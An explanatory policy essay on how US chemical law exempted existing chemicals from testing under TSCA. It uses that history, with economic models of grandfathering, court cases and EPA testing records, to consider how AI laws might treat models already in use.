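# What the failure to test existing chemicals under US law implies for AI models already in use

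## What is grandfathering, and why do lawmakers use it?

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), passed in 1976, is the main US law on industrial chemicals. It requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making or importing a new chemical, so that the agency can review it first. Chemicals already on the market went through no such review. Companies reported them to EPA in 1978, and EPA listed them in the TSCA Inventory, whose 1982 version held about 62,000 substances, according to EPA's *About the TSCA Chemical Substance Inventory*. A listed substance counts as an "existing chemical", and its makers could go on selling it. In the decades that followed, EPA required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

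Lawmakers who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice. By the time an AI law takes effect, people will already be using many models whose developers did not have to comply with it. The law can apply to those models immediately, after a delay, only if they change, or never. Exempting them might leave AI regulators in the position EPA was in, with authority over many products but little knowledge of what they do.

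### The forms an exemption takes

Grandfathering exempts things that existed before a rule's cutoff date from some or all of the rule, either temporarily or permanently. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2008) lists examples from pollution control, zoning, building codes, professional licensing and firearm ownership. Grandfathering comes in three forms.

Some exemptions are permanent. If a town decides that houses must stand 50 feet from the road, a house already standing at 30 feet can usually stay there forever. TSCA permanently exempted existing chemicals from the review required for new ones, but EPA kept the power to require tests of an existing chemical or to restrict it. Bergeson and Engler (2026) point out in *TSCA Chemical Safety* that many people mistook the exemption for approval, and that manufacturers built processes and supply chains on chemicals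 that EPA had not assessed.

Other exemptions last until the thing they cover changes substantially. The Clean Air Act holds power plants built after 1970 to stricter pollution standards than older ones, but an older plant can lose its exemption if its owner makes a modification that significantly raises emissions. Routine maintenance does not count as a modification. Similarly, zoning rules often require an owner who spends more than, say, half a building's value on altering it to bring it up to the current code.

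A law can also give existing things a later deadline. A 1998 bill from Senator Patrick Leahy would have given existing power plants ten years to meet the standards for new ones. The European Union's AI Act gives older general-purpose models a later deadline and exempts many older high-risk systems until their design changes significantly.

### How laboratories test a chemical

Toxicologists test a chemical mainly by giving measured amounts of it to animals or cells and looking for damage. Many of these tests are short, but the standard cancer test takes about two years, which is most of a rodent's life. The US government's National Toxicology Program generally uses rats and mice, with 50 animals of each sex at each of three dose levels and in an untreated control group. That makes 800 animals, and *Carcinogenicity Testing for the 21st Century* (Casey, 2022) puts the usual total at about 1,000.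 Groups of this size would probably not reveal a cancer that strikes one animal in a thousand, so toxicologists use high doses and estimate the effects of lower ones from the results. Under the TSCA test guideline, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, the highest dose should cause signs of toxicity without shortening the animals' lives except through tumors, and the lowest should cause no toxicity. Test guidelines from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are detailed enough for laboratories around the world to run a test in the same way. Before testing begins, EPA can need three to five years to finalize a test rule, the regulation that makes companies test a chemical, and the companies then need two to two and a half years to carry it out, according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation*.

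### How developers train, release and evaluate an AI model

The AI models that lawmakers mostly have in mind, such as the language models behind chatbots, are very large mathematical functions. A model's behavior depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which software sets during training. The software runs the model on enormous amounts of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Developers then train the model further on sample answers, ratings of its output and tasks with checkable results. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. A common estimate for language models is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about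 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some AI laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Compute is only a rough proxy for danger, but a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

Developers release models in two main ways. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers and users reach it over the internet, so the provider can change it, add filters or withdraw it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, and nobody can recall the copies. Evaluators test both kinds by asking fixed sets of questions, setting tasks such as finding security flaws in software, and trying to talk the model into giving harmful help, which they call red-teaming. A round of tests can take hours or weeks, whereas a cancer study takes years, but the results are less settled. AI evaluators have no methods as widely accepted as the OECD's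 for testing chemicals, and a model that fails a task at release may manage it a year later with better instructions or supporting software. Retroactive evaluation, which means testing a product under a rule adopted after it entered use, can therefore reveal abilities that nobody saw at release.

### Why lawmakers exempt what already exists

The best economic argument for grandfathering is that changing an old thing costs more than building a new one correctly, and often achieves less. Shavell's example is a factory that installed an approved smoke scrubber five years ago. A better and cheaper scrubber is now available, and a new factory should install it. The existing factory would have to buy the new scrubber, remove the old one and perhaps rebuild around the replacement, and the public would gain only the improvement over the old scrubber.

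Shavell then works through a case like this with numbers. A firm has a safety device that holds the risk of a $700,000 accident at 7 percent. A better device costs $20,000 and would lower the risk to 5 percent. The benefit is 2 percent of $700,000, or $14,000, which is less than the new device costs, so the firm should keep the old one. Now suppose that the accident would do $900,000 of harm and that a $22,000 device would lower the risk to 4 percent. The benefit is $27,000, so the firm should switch. If removing the old device costs another $8,000, the total cost rises to $30,000 and the firm should keep the old device. But if the firm is already renovating, so that removal adds only $1,000, it should switch. This is the rationale for ending an exemption when a product changes, because the owner is already doing some of the work that an upgrade requires.

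The argument applies less well to chemicals than it first seems, for two reasons. First, a new scrubber had little benefit in Shavell's example because the old factory already had one. Where a firm took no earlier precaution, a new requirement brings its full benefit, and only the extra cost of complying late can justify an exemption. EPA's *New Chemicals and Existing Chemicals* explains that no comprehensive law required anyone to review new chemicals before 1976. A later review would therefore usually not duplicate an earlier one. Second, a two-year rat study costs about the same whether the chemical went on sale in 1950 or will go on sale next year. Manufacturers face retrofit costs only if the result is bad and they have to change their processes. The cost argument is a fairly good reason to be careful about restricting existing chemicals, but a poor reason not to test them.

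Another common reason is that existing firms relied on the old rules. When Congress imposed new pollution controls on power plants and factories in 1977, under a program called New Source Review, it exempted existing facilities. Hsu (2006) recounts the reasoning that a sudden change would frustrate owners' expectations and discourage investment, and that a democratic government should not change the rules midway. Shavell agrees that firms that made lasting investments to comply with the old rules have a claim to exemption, because replacing those investments may waste money, but rejects the broader worry that firms will hold back from an activity if its standards might rise later. A firm that meets a legal standard does not pay for the harm it still causes, so too many firms tend to enter harmful activities, and some discouragement does no damage. Newcomers also have a fairness complaint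 when they must meet a stricter standard than their established competitors.

Regulators also have limited staff and time. Bergeson and Engler write that in the late 1970s EPA was busy setting up the Inventory, the review of new chemicals and the rules on records and imports, and existing chemicals were not a priority. Before 2016, EPA made somewhat more than 700 decisions a year on notices of new chemicals. At 700 a year, a similar review of 62,000 existing chemicals would have taken roughly 89 years. But this backlog seems to be a better reason for setting priorities than for a general exemption. EPA later estimated that only about 15,000 of the 70,000 substances then on the Inventory were in commerce. Reviewing those at the same pace would have taken about 21 years.

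Politics may well explain grandfathering better than the other reasons do. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, reviews research on standards that depend on when a product or plant entered use. Established firms often favor strict rules for newcomers, which keep competitors out and protect profits. Owners of existing equipment know who they are and can organize, as California car owners did in the 1960s when they defeated a plan to make them retrofit their cars. Future buyers of new cars cannot do the same, and factories that have not been built have no employees who can vote. Environmental groups often go along because a strict standard for new plants at least looks like progress. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, adds that when a strict rule keeps a useful new product off the market, consumers do not know what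 they have lost.

Even so, health and safety rules often apply to existing property, as Shavell notes. Courts have upheld requirements that owners of septic tanks connect to a new sewer, and that a company get a safety permit for a roof sign it had already put up. These measures cost relatively little and have large benefits.

### Why exempt products stay in use longer

The main objection to grandfathering is that it gives people a reason to hold on to old things, because the rule makes new ones more expensive and exempts the old ones.

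Huber traces part of the problem to legal procedure. Congress usually has agencies screen new risks, so a company must ask permission first and show that its product is acceptable. The agency can refuse because it does not know enough. For old risks, Congress usually has agencies set standards, so a company can carry on until the agency has gathered enough evidence to intervene. TSCA is one of Huber's examples. The burden of data, meaning the duty to produce evidence about risk, falls on the maker of a new product but on the agency when the product is old. Delay also favors the old product, which keeps earning money while the agency deliberates. Huber gives the example of a pesticide that needs $20 million of tests and would earn its maker $19 million. The company will never submit it for review, even if it is completely safe, and farmers will keep using whatever it would have replaced.

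Huber's main complaint was that the government treats new technology too harshly. Someone who agrees might want to loosen the rules for new products instead of testing old ones, though the complaint could support either change.

Stavins sets out the economics with a simple model of when a firm scraps a machine. Each machine earns net revenue NR a year and costs C(t) a year to maintain, and that cost rises with the machine's age t. In a competitive industry the owner runs the machine until age T, when C(T) = NR and there is nothing left to earn. A firm buys a new machine only if the revenue left after maintenance, added up over the machine's life and discounted for time, covers the purchase price M:

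∫₀ᵀ [NR − C(t)] e⁻ʳᵗ dt ≥ M

where r is the interest rate. A rule that applies only to new machines raises M. Firms buy fewer of them, and NR has to rise before buying one makes sense again. Owners of old machines get the higher revenue without paying the higher price, so the age at which maintenance eats up the revenue comes later. If newer machines are also cleaner, a stricter rule for new machines can increase total pollution for a while.

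Setting stricter standards only for new products can raise pollution for a time, because people keep their old ones longer. This has happened, at least on a small scale, with the 1981 US emission standards for new cars. Stavins reports an estimate by the economist Howard Gruenspecht that the standards reduced new car sales by 2 to 5 percent over the first five years as people kept their old cars. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2 percent higher, while nitrogen oxide emissions fell throughout. After six years, emissions of all three were lower. The increase was temporary because cars wear out fairly quickly. Power plants last for decades, so a similar increase in their emissions can last much longer.

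Studies of power plants offer strong evidence that grandfathering extends plants' lives, and more mixed evidence that it increases pollution. One study in Stavins's review, by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, found that environmental regulation raised the age of plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found some evidence that owners spent less on old coal plants for fear of losing the exemption, but no discernible effect on the plants' operations. But the more recent *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) found effects on both lifespan and pollution. It used differences between state rules on sulfur dioxide to compare exempt boilers with boilers subject to the federal standards for new ones. The exemption made a boiler 60 percent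 less likely to retire in a given year and added around 1,150 hours to its annual operation. The paper put the damage from the extra sulfur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year, even though many stricter policies had since come into force.

The incentive to keep an old plant depends partly on the terms of the exemption. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, argue that it grows if the owner can modernize the plant without meeting the new standards. But if changing the plant ends the exemption, owners avoid changes, including ones that would make the plant more efficient and less polluting. In Shavell's model, some owners stop investing exactly at the point where they would lose the exemption.

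Industrial chemicals do not wear out, so Stavins's maintenance costs have no close equivalent for them. But regulators treat new and existing chemicals differently in much the same way. EPA staff wrote of a "new chemical bias", in which the agency could end up restricting a new chemical while an existing one of similar or greater toxicity stayed on sale without controls.

### How remaining life changes the answer

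In an example with invented numbers, a retrofit costs 10 and prevents harm of 3 a year. The retrofit is clearly worthwhile if the product will stay in use for ten more years, since it prevents harm of 30, but not if the product will be gone in two years, since it then prevents harm of only 6. It breaks even after three years and four months, or about three years and nine months if future harm is discounted at 5 percent a year.

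| Harm prevented per year | Years left in use | Total harm prevented | Gain after the cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 15 | 5 |

The last two rows compare a dangerous product near the end of its life with one that is a quarter as dangerous and has ten years left. The case for a retrofit is stronger for the milder product. Remaining life generally matters as much as danger, because the harm a retrofit prevents is the annual harm multiplied by the years left.

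The exemption can also keep a product in use for longer. Suppose that a regulator exempts a product because it expects the product to disappear in two years. If the exemption makes the product cheaper than its replacements, the product may stay for ten years, and the total harm would then be 30 instead of the 6 that the regulator accepted. Shavell's proposal for power plants would limit this risk by putting an end date on the exemption or making the owner show evidence for continuing it.

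The regulator usually does not know the annual harm in advance, so it must also decide whether to test. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the product does harm of 3 a year, that otherwise it does none, and that a test costing 1 would show which is true. With ten years left, the test has a one-in-five chance of leading to a retrofit that gains 20, so it is worth 4 on average, well above its cost. With two years left, no result would justify the retrofit, so the test is worth nothing unless there is a cheaper way to act on the result. For a hosted AI model there often is, because the provider can add a filter or withdraw the model earlier than planned. With an open-weight model, the regulator may not even be able to estimate the years left, because people can keep using downloaded copies indefinitely.

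## Why did the 1976 law leave most existing chemicals untested?

TSCA let EPA order tests of existing chemicals but never required the agency to review those chemicals, and Bergeson and Engler attribute much of the later failure to the lack of that requirement. The other main cause was that EPA had to gather a good deal of evidence about a chemical before it could order the manufacturer to test it.

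### How the Inventory separated old chemicals from new ones

Whether a substance counted as existing or new depended only on whether companies had reported it for the first Inventory, regardless of its known or suspected hazards. TSCA requires a 90-day notice, called a premanufacture notice, for a new chemical.

A new chemical becomes an existing one when EPA has finished its review, production begins, and EPA adds the chemical to the Inventory. Any company can then make it in any amount and for any use without telling EPA, unless the agency has written a separate rule about significant new uses. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) counted about 10,000 such additions and found that EPA had generally not looked at those chemicals again. By 2005 there were about 20,000 additions, and the Inventory had grown to more than 82,000 substances.

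The law required EPA to review new chemicals within 90 days but set no deadline for existing ones. GAO found that the agency gave priority to the new-chemical reviews because the law required them. In the early 1990s, the office responsible for both put more emphasis on existing chemicals but could not get more money for the work.

### What EPA had to show before it could order a test

Congress declared in TSCA that the companies that make and process chemicals should be responsible for developing data on their effects. Section 4 of the act made those companies carry out the tests and share the cost, but only after EPA had issued a test rule for the chemical. To issue one, EPA had to make three findings:

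1. Either the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, or companies make it in substantial quantities and it also enters the environment in substantial quantities or reaches people to a significant or substantial degree.
2. The existing data are not enough to determine or predict the chemical's effects.
3. Testing is necessary to obtain the missing data.

EPA then had to publish a proposed rule, take written and oral comments, answer them, and publish a final rule with its findings. A company could challenge the rule in a federal appeals court, which would set it aside unless "substantial evidence" in the record supported it.

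Under the risk finding, EPA needed some evidence that a chemical was dangerous before it could require a test to learn whether it was. Denison calls this a Catch-22 in *A near-sisyphusian task*, a 2011 post for the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund. He writes that EPA could rarely make the risk finding because it lacked the data that a test would provide, and that it relied on production and exposure in virtually all of its test rules.

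That second route did not require any suspicion of harm, but it required facts about exposure that EPA often did not have either. The agency needed to know how many people came into contact with a chemical, in what way, in what amount and for how long. It could not measure this for thousands of chemicals, so it mostly estimated. GAO describes EPA's review of 2-mercaptobenzothiazole, a chemical used mainly to make rubber. A federal survey from the early 1970s suggested that as many as 558,893 workers might be exposed, while another from the early 1980s put the number at 2,398. EPA staff could only guess why the numbers differed. The number was important because tests had suggested that the chemical might harm fetuses.

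Customers further down the supply chain sometimes used a chemical in ways its manufacturer did not know about, and TSCA gave EPA no authority to collect information from those customers. EPA could require manufacturers to report production and exposure data or to submit unpublished safety studies, but each required a separate rule under section 8. A test rule could be the third rule EPA issued for the same chemical. For one group of 19 chemicals that Denison followed, EPA issued the two information rules in the summer of 2006, proposed the test rule in July 2008 and finalized it in January 2011. The White House budget office reviewed the test rule twice during that process.

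### How courts interpreted the standard

The leading decision on how strong the first evidence of risk had to be is *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It concerned 2-ethylhexanoic acid (EHA), a liquid that factories use up completely in making metal soaps and other industrial products.

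In May 1984 the Interagency Testing Committee, a group of federal scientists that TSCA set up to recommend chemicals for testing, put EHA on its priority list. EPA had some animal studies suggesting that EHA and similar chemicals damage the liver and cause fetal malformations. It had no direct evidence that anyone was exposed, but it knew that about 400 workers handled 20 to 25 million pounds of EHA a year and that no federal regulation required them to wear gloves. The manufacturers replied that workers wore gloves anyway, and paid a consultant for a survey to support this. EPA criticized the survey's methods and ordered three sets of animal tests in November 1986.

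The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade group, argued that EPA could order tests only after showing that a chemical more likely than not posed an unreasonable risk. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, mainly because the law let EPA restrict a chemical that "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk but order tests of one that "may present" such a risk. A House committee had explained in 1976 that requiring EPA to establish the risk first would defeat the purpose of the testing power, since EPA should then regulate the chemical instead of testing it. The court held that EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that people were exposed to the chemical and that it was toxic enough at that exposure to pose an unreasonable risk. EPA could infer exposure from how factories made and used the chemical. Even rare or one-time exposure could be enough, because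 a single dose of some chemicals may harm a fetus.

This was a fairly low standard, and EPA had met it partly with studies of similar molecules, so it did not have to prove that a chemical was harmful before ordering tests. But the court confirmed that judges should review the record for a test rule more closely than for most agency decisions, and that EPA had to identify the facts behind its suspicion. EPA had to rebut the industry's evidence about exposure only if that evidence showed that the chance of a risky exposure was no more than theoretical. The last EHA test results reached EPA in June 1988, four years after the committee's recommendation. In one of the studies, researchers dosed animals for 90 days.

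EPA also had difficulty requiring tests on the basis of exposure, as the Fifth Circuit's *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1990) showed. The case was about cumene, one of the 50 chemicals US companies produce in the largest amounts. EPA first proposed tests on grounds of both risk and exposure, then dropped the risk finding after the industry submitted negative results. It relied instead on an estimate that factories released 3 million pounds of cumene into the air each year, in areas where about 13.5 million people lived. The industry estimated that factories released 844,000 pounds.

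The court accepted EPA's numbers and agreed that this route required no evidence of risk. But it sent the rule back because EPA had never explained what made a quantity or an exposure "substantial". In 1981 the agency had said that numerical definitions were not yet feasible or desirable, and it had published nothing more since. The court left the rule in force while EPA worked out its criteria, because the first tests were probably already finished.

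EPA later used numerical thresholds, which Denison lists as production of a million pounds a year, release of a million pounds or a tenth of production, and exposure of 1,000 workers, 10,000 consumers or 100,000 members of the general public. Cumene would easily meet them. EHA, with 400 exposed workers and no exposed consumers, would not meet the thresholds for human exposure, so EPA would probably have needed to make the risk finding for a chemical like that.

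### How few tests EPA required

By the end of fiscal year 1989, thirteen years after Congress passed TSCA, EPA had complete test data on six chemicals, according to GAO's *EPA's Chemical Testing Program Has Made Little Progress* (1990). A year later GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) put the number at 22. By May 1994 EPA had issued 30 test rules covering 121 chemicals, and by 2005 its rules covered 185, about 0.3 percent of the original 62,000.

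EPA reviewed somewhat more existing chemicals than were tested, but still only about 1,200 by 1994, or 2 percent of the 62,000, and GAO still gave the figure as 2 percent in 2005. For each review, EPA staff spent about 100 hours compiling whatever they could find on the chemical and filling the gaps with computer estimates, without any new testing. GAO thought even the 2 percent figure overstated EPA's progress, because many reviews left out some of a chemical's uses and others had gone out of date as production grew. EPA considered some 16,000 chemicals a higher priority because of their structure and production volume. It was completing about 100 reviews a year, so reviewing all of them would have taken about 160 years.

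EPA officials told GAO in 1994 that a test rule could take up to 24 to 30 months, and in 2005 that it took two to ten years. GAO testimony from 2013 gave an estimate of three to five years. EPA was making more effort by then, but it had required tests of only 34 chemicals since 2009.

According to the 1994 figures, a test rule cost EPA between $68,500 and $234,000 and covered four chemicals on average. At that rate, rules for all 16,000 priority chemicals would have cost the agency roughly $274 million to $936 million, not including what companies would have paid for the tests. EPA's budget for reviewing existing chemicals and managing their risks was about $11.2 million that year.

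Industry representatives told GAO that EPA already had enough authority, because it could use section 8 to collect the data that companies held and then order tests to fill any gaps. EPA officials answered that writing two sets of rules was slow, costly and inefficient. The industry's argument was reasonable for individual chemicals, as the EHA case had shown, but EPA's answer seems more convincing for thousands of them. EPA lacked a way to require tests without building a separate case for every chemical.

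Some of the delay was EPA's fault. Its guidance called for staff to evaluate a company's test results within five months, but GAO found in 1991 that EPA had taken an average of two years on the 13 chemicals it had finished. When EPA scientists and an outside contractor agreed that tests of a group of industrial solvents had not properly examined effects on the nervous system, the agency did nothing about the problem for another two years. GAO also reported in 1990 that members of the Interagency Testing Committee often missed meetings, which contributed to a shortage of the data the committee needed for its recommendations.

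### Why EPA turned to negotiation

After each of the committee's recommendations, EPA had one year to start writing a test rule or publish its reasons for not doing so. To get tests faster, the agency began in 1979 to negotiate voluntary testing agreements with manufacturers instead. In 1984 a federal court in New York ruled that this violated TSCA. The court reasoned that EPA would not have negotiated for tests unless it believed they were necessary, and that this belief required it to choose between the two options in the statute.

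EPA responded in 1986 with formal consent agreements, which it believed it could enforce against the companies that signed them. GAO found in 2005 that testing under these agreements usually began in less than a year, and that EPA did not need to make the findings about risk or exposure. But the agreements worked only with willing companies, and because TSCA did not mention them, EPA conceded in a legal memorandum that its authority was "not free from doubt". By 2005 the agency had used them for about 60 chemicals.

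### What surveys found about the missing data

Universities, companies and the National Toxicology Program tested some chemicals for other reasons, but this did not fully make up for the small number of tests under TSCA. Several surveys still found large gaps in the data.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, did the broadest study in 1984. The Council drew a sample from the entire Inventory and looked for data on health effects. GAO reports that it found no toxicity information for almost 80 percent of the chemicals.

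More data existed on chemicals in heavy use, though often not much. In 1989 EPA staff checked what data existed for about 1,300 substances on an international list of high-volume chemicals, but not whether the data were reliable. They found data on general toxicity or the effects of a single exposure for more than half of the substances, on aquatic toxicity for 41 percent, and on effects on reproduction or development for less than a quarter.

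In 1998 EPA examined 2,863 chemicals that companies had produced or imported in amounts above one million pounds in 1990. It looked for public data on six basic points that governments had agreed were needed for a first screening of a chemical's toxicity and its behavior in the environment. GAO reported the following results:

| Public data on the six basic points | Share of chemicals | Approximate number |
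|---|---|---|
| All six | 7% | 200 |
| One to five | 50% | 1,430 |
| None | 43% | 1,230 |

These surveys measured what outsiders could find, which was probably less than companies knew. TSCA required a company to tell EPA about information suggesting a substantial risk, but generally not about a test that found no harm. Some chemicals with no public data may therefore have had reassuring results in a company's files. Missing data are not evidence that a chemical is dangerous. The 1998 survey does show that EPA could not have completed even a first screening of 93 percent of the most heavily used chemicals from public sources.

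### What the voluntary program delivered

EPA responded to these gaps in 1998 with another, much larger voluntary program, the High Production Volume (HPV) Challenge, which it launched with the American Chemistry Council, the American Petroleum Institute and Environmental Defense (now the Environmental Defense Fund). The program covered about 2,800 chemicals that companies had made or imported in amounts above a million pounds in 1990. Companies would "sponsor" a chemical and supply a basic set of hazard data from existing studies, computer models or new tests. The partners aimed to make all the data public by 2005.

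The HPV Challenge covered far more chemicals than section 4 had. GAO reported in 2005 that companies had not agreed to provide data on about 300 of the program's chemicals, which implies that they had agreed to do so for around 2,500. EPA's test rules had covered 185 chemicals in nearly three decades. This comparison somewhat overstates what the HPV Challenge achieved, because a sponsor could meet its commitment without running a new test. Karen Florini, an attorney at Environmental Defense, called the program "clearly valuable; it's just limited" in Black's *GAO Sounds Off on Chemical Regulation* (2005), and complained that EPA had not yet released the database, six years after the program began.

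The chemicals that nobody sponsored were called orphans, and in 2006 GAO still counted more than 200 of them. Charles Auer, who ran the EPA office in charge, and an industry representative both told Black that companies could have various reasons for refusing to sponsor a chemical. For example, some US manufacturers would provide data only if foreign competitors exporting the same chemical to the United States shared the cost, and the competitors would not. A test rule solves this problem because it applies to everyone who makes or imports the chemical.

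EPA had promised at the start to write test rules for the orphans. It proposed the first in 2000, for 37 chemicals. When it finalized the rule more than five years later, Denison writes, it could make the necessary findings for only 17, and it later withdrew the requirements for one of those. The second rule, in 2011, covered 19 chemicals, five of which were also in the first. In more than a decade, EPA had required basic tests of 30 high-volume chemicals.

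The list of chemicals was also fixed, so it left out hundreds whose volume passed a million pounds a year after 1990. The industry said it would supply data on about 500 of these, but GAO doubted that the results would be sufficient or arrive on time. EPA had no program for chemicals that companies made in small amounts but might later make in large ones. The HPV Challenge produced only screening data, and even if the data looked worrying, EPA still had to meet TSCA's much stricter standard for restricting a chemical. EPA had rarely tried to restrict one since a court overturned most of its asbestos ban in 1991.

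### How confidentiality kept data out of use

Companies could also mark information they gave EPA as confidential business information, which EPA then generally had to keep from the public, state governments and foreign regulators. Companies have good reasons to protect a formula or manufacturing process from competitors, but they used the label freely. EPA officials told GAO that about 95 percent of premanufacture notices contained at least one confidentiality claim.

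Many of these confidentiality claims were probably unnecessary. After EPA began a program to challenge them in August 1990, companies withdrew or amended more than 600 in about two years. But each challenge took staff time, and by 2005 EPA was making only about 14 a year. Companies gave up nearly all of the claims it challenged. EPA picked the claims that looked weakest, so that success rate can't be generalized to all confidentiality claims, but it suggests that more challenges would have released more data.

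Secrecy made the data harder for government officials to use. When Illinois officials got access to TSCA data for a study, they found the toxicity information useful for deciding which substances to include in emergency plans. They also identified companies that had reported to EPA but had not made the reports that state law required. EPA had to protect the data as carefully as documents classified "secret". GAO found that most EPA offices did not know what data the agency held under TSCA, and that those that knew avoided using them because of the trouble involved.

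Even results that were not secret could be hard to find. In 1991 anyone could read summaries of section 4 test results at EPA headquarters, but EPA had not published them in scientific journals or databases. The main databases accepted only peer-reviewed results, and nobody had reviewed these.

### Why new chemicals also went mostly untested

TSCA did not require companies to test a new chemical before they notified EPA, and they generally did not, although people often describe the law as if EPA tested new chemicals and ignored old ones. GAO reported in 2005 that most notices contained no test data, and that only about 15 percent contained health or safety data.

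EPA mostly predicted a new chemical's effects from its structure, using computer models to compare the molecule with similar ones already tested. This method is called structure-activity analysis. EPA ended its review of about 80 percent of notices after this first screening. In 1993 EPA and European regulators compared these predictions with results from tests that Europe required for new chemicals. EPA was good at identifying chemicals that break down slowly, but was often wrong about physical properties such as vapor pressure, which affects how much of a chemical people breathe in. A company could have measured vapor pressure for about $2,000. A 2001 study by the manufacturer PPG found that the models predicted toxicity to trout very accurately but were wrong about algae growth in about a quarter of cases.

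EPA defended the models as a screening tool. Based on limited studies, it believed they were more likely to flag a safe chemical than to miss a dangerous one. Auer also argued that full testing, at around $250,000 a chemical, would discourage companies from developing better products before they knew whether anyone would buy them. Market figures give this some support. Of more than 20,000 chemicals that EPA had reviewed by 1994, about 10,000 went into production and only about 2,000 became commercially significant. Testing them all in advance at Auer's price would have cost about $2.5 million for each commercially significant chemical. This is a reason to delay expensive tests until production grows, but it does not justify skipping cheap ones.

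Missing data on existing chemicals also made these predictions worse. A comparison with similar molecules works only if someone has tested them, and nobody had tested most of the chemicals on the Inventory. EPA officials told GAO that more test results, including those showing that a chemical was harmless, would have improved the models.

EPA had much more leverage over new chemicals. If it lacked the data to evaluate one and suspected a risk or expected substantial exposure, it could restrict or block production until the company supplied the data. This gave companies a reason to act quickly that makers of existing chemicals did not have. GAO found that EPA refused to let production start without tests for only about 2 percent of new chemicals, but that these cases supplied 80 percent of the test data from its new-chemical reviews. In more than 1,600 cases companies withdrew their notices,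 sometimes after learning that EPA planned to ask for tests or impose controls. By 2005 EPA's reviews had led to some action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals.

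## What happened to existing chemicals that turned out to be dangerous?

The makers of EHA, the chemical in the D.C. Circuit case, lost their challenge to testing. EPA concluded from the test results that EHA was dangerous but did nothing to restrict it. GAO found that EPA had treated two other chemicals, octylphenol and cyclohexanone, the same way. More than 839,000 workers came into contact with cyclohexanone, which had harmed embryos and fetuses in laboratory animals. EPA officials replied that none of the three chemicals posed an "unreasonable risk", the condition that section 6 of TSCA set for restricting an existing chemical. The law did not define the phrase, and EPA had no written criteria for applying it.

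A regulator can leave a dangerous chemical on the market because it does not know about the danger, or because it knows but cannot act. More testing directly helps only when the regulator does not know. Asbestos is the best-known example of a regulator knowing about a danger but being unable to act. PFOA, one of the long-lasting fluorinated compounds often called forever chemicals, stayed on the market because EPA did not know enough about the danger, although its makers knew much more.

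### How few chemicals EPA restricted

GAO's 1994 report says in one place that EPA had regulated nine chemicals under TSCA and in another that it had regulated five existing ones. Both numbers are correct. The nine include four new chemicals, all ingredients of metalworking fluid, which EPA regulated in 1984. The five existing chemicals were these:

| Existing chemical | What EPA restricted | Limits of the restriction |
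|---|---|---|
| PCBs | Manufacture, distribution, use and disposal | TSCA itself required EPA to regulate them |
| Chlorofluorocarbons | Use in aerosol spray cans | Other uses ended later, under the Clean Air Act |
| Dioxin | Land disposal of one kind, by one manufacturer | Other companies only had to notify EPA |
| Asbestos | Nearly all products | A court overturned most of the rule in 1991 |
| Hexavalent chromium | Use in commercial cooling towers | Industrial cooling towers were not covered |

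Without PCBs, which Congress chose, and asbestos, three chemicals remain in almost 18 years, and EPA restricted each of them only narrowly.

This count somewhat understates what the government did about dangerous chemicals, because EPA usually treated TSCA as a way to fill gaps in other laws and left most problems to other agencies. But those agencies had their own priorities. EPA told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, that formaldehyde and three other chemicals posed a significant risk to workers. EPA did not call the risk unreasonable, given the cost of regulation and the available substitutes, so OSHA did not have to respond.

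### Why the asbestos ban took ten years

Doctors had suspected for decades that asbestos was harmful, and by the 1960s scientists broadly agreed that it caused lung disease and cancer. EPA announced in 1979 that it would consider regulating asbestos under TSCA. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and EPA concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure, according to the history in the Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). EPA did not issue a ban until July 1989.

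Members of Congress later said that EPA had spent this decade on a long scientific analysis, and took that as proof that TSCA was unworkable. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) disputes that account using EPA's internal files from the National Archives. From 1981 to 1983, under President Reagan's first appointees, the agency tried to negotiate a voluntary phaseout of asbestos with the industry instead of writing a rule. New EPA leaders had two draft rules ready by spring 1984 and sent them to the White House budget office, which was supposed to finish its review in 60 days. After lobbying by asbestos manufacturers and the Canadian government, the budget office refused to release the drafts and pressed EPA to hand responsibility for asbestos to OSHA.

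The two agencies also disagreed about how to value the lives a ban would save. EPA's staff objected to putting any price on a life, while the budget office wanted them to set one and to discount future benefits by 10 percent a year. Asbestos cancers often appear decades after exposure, and at that rate a death prevented 30 years from now counts for about 6 percent of a death prevented today. At 3 percent, it would count for about 41 percent.

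A congressional investigation eventually forced the budget office to relent, and EPA published a single proposal in January 1986. TSCA then required hearings at which opponents could question witnesses. Twenty-five groups testified, EPA officials answered questions for nine days, and the process took nearly three more years. Rothschild calculates that the voluntary talks, the budget office's obstruction and these procedures took almost seven of the ten years.

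The delay also weakened the case for the ban. In 1984 EPA estimated that its rules would prevent 2,279 deaths. By 1986 the estimate had fallen to about 1,000, mostly because OSHA was tightening its own limits on workplace exposure. By 1989, after companies had dropped several asbestos products, it was no more than 202.

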